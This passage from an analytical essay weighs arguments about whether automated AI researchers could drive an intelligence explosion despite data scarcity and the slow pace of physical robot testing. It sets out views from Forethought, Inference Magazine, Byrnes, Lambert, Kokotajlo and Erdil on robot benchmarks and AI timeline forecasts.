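The human brain shows that high sample efficiency is possible, but not how hard it is to reproduce. An example like this is more useful when people can inspect it. Engineers can copy a rival's machine by taking it apart, but neuroscientists cannot yet work out the brain's learning algorithm by examining its tissue. For now, the brain mostly gives automated researchers a reason to start searching.

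Forethought has two replies to the worry about difficulty. First, the automated researchers it describes would have a far better search procedure than evolution, because they could aim for transfer and measure it. Second, they would be numerous and fast, so they could try many approaches in parallel if current methods hit a limit. These are good reasons to expect a better search than evolution's, but they are not enough to estimate whether it would take one year or thirty.

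Inference Magazine objects that progress in AI research will not carry over to robots at the same speed, because developers can test an automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer but must test a better robot algorithm on a robot. Telling a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time takes about 900 trials of each, or 57 hours of robot time per policy at the 3.8 minutes per trial that Wang and colleagues' programs typically took. Inference Magazine accepts that automated researchers could reduce the amount of testing on robots by building better simulations.

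In a comment on that essay, Byrnes argues that nobody would need to search for robot algorithms. People can operate an unfamiliar robot after hours of practice, so a system that had really been through an intelligence explosion should be able to pilot one too. Physical tests by Wang and colleagues offer some support. GPT-6 Astra averaged 41.4% when it wrote a program in advance and 88.0% when it controlled the robot live, looking at new images and correcting mistakes. But live control took a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt, and each live score is based on five scenes per task. Byrnes also assumes a system that already learns as a person does, which moves the problem back to step 3.

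Another objection is that automated AI research may itself lack data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI. He points out that AI research takes many skills people learn on the job, such as judging which experiments are worth running, and that much of this knowledge exists only in their heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays to add up to several years. He also suspects that automated researchers will be worst at finding new approaches. Sceptics in the article argue that synthetic data poses a circular problem, because a model needs realistic examples of messy physical situations to understand them but cannot generate those examples without that understanding.

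Forethought partly agrees. It expects AI systems to understand new techniques less well than old ones, because less will have been written about them, and it expects the supply of expert human examples to run out. But it argues that progress would still speed up, because these handicaps slow every step by a similar proportion. Two steps that would have taken four months and one month might take six months and six weeks. Forethought would be surprised if the handicaps made the explosion take more than twice as long. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" to supply the data.

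The reply about proportions works for software, but not for any step that research cannot speed up. If every round of robot testing takes at least two weeks, researchers can complete no more than 26 rounds a year, however clever they become. Forethought's best answer is that the explosion would happen on digital tasks and need real-world checks only near the end. That holds if the missing piece is a compact learning rule, but if it is a physical prior, researchers would need those checks midway through the search, and the pace of testing would limit how quickly they could find it.

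### Forecasts

Patel's forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 depends on AI research resembling the mathematics that AI now does well. In his November essay, Patel argues that both contain many well-defined problems where persistence and wide knowledge help, and that AI companies care more about whether a method works than why. He cites METR, an independent evaluation group, which concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. This is good evidence that automated research can speed up work that can be scored quickly and reliably. The robot experiments show how hard it is to score work that way outside a computer.

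Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that AI models will be superhuman at running large training jobs within a few years and that experiments will become much easier, but he does not expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, automated researchers would refine today's data-intensive methods and leave step 3 undone.

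*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks an explosion is more likely than not within a few years, and expects data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once it happens. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. He defines it as rapid progress with a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real data, the condition Forethought's argument requires. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040.

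Yet Erdil also expects that during 2027 AI systems will be able to control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He thinks this is likely even without an explosion, so he must expect existing methods and growing data to be enough. A robot that folds laundry in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had found the missing algorithm. We would learn more from how many hours it had to practise folding.
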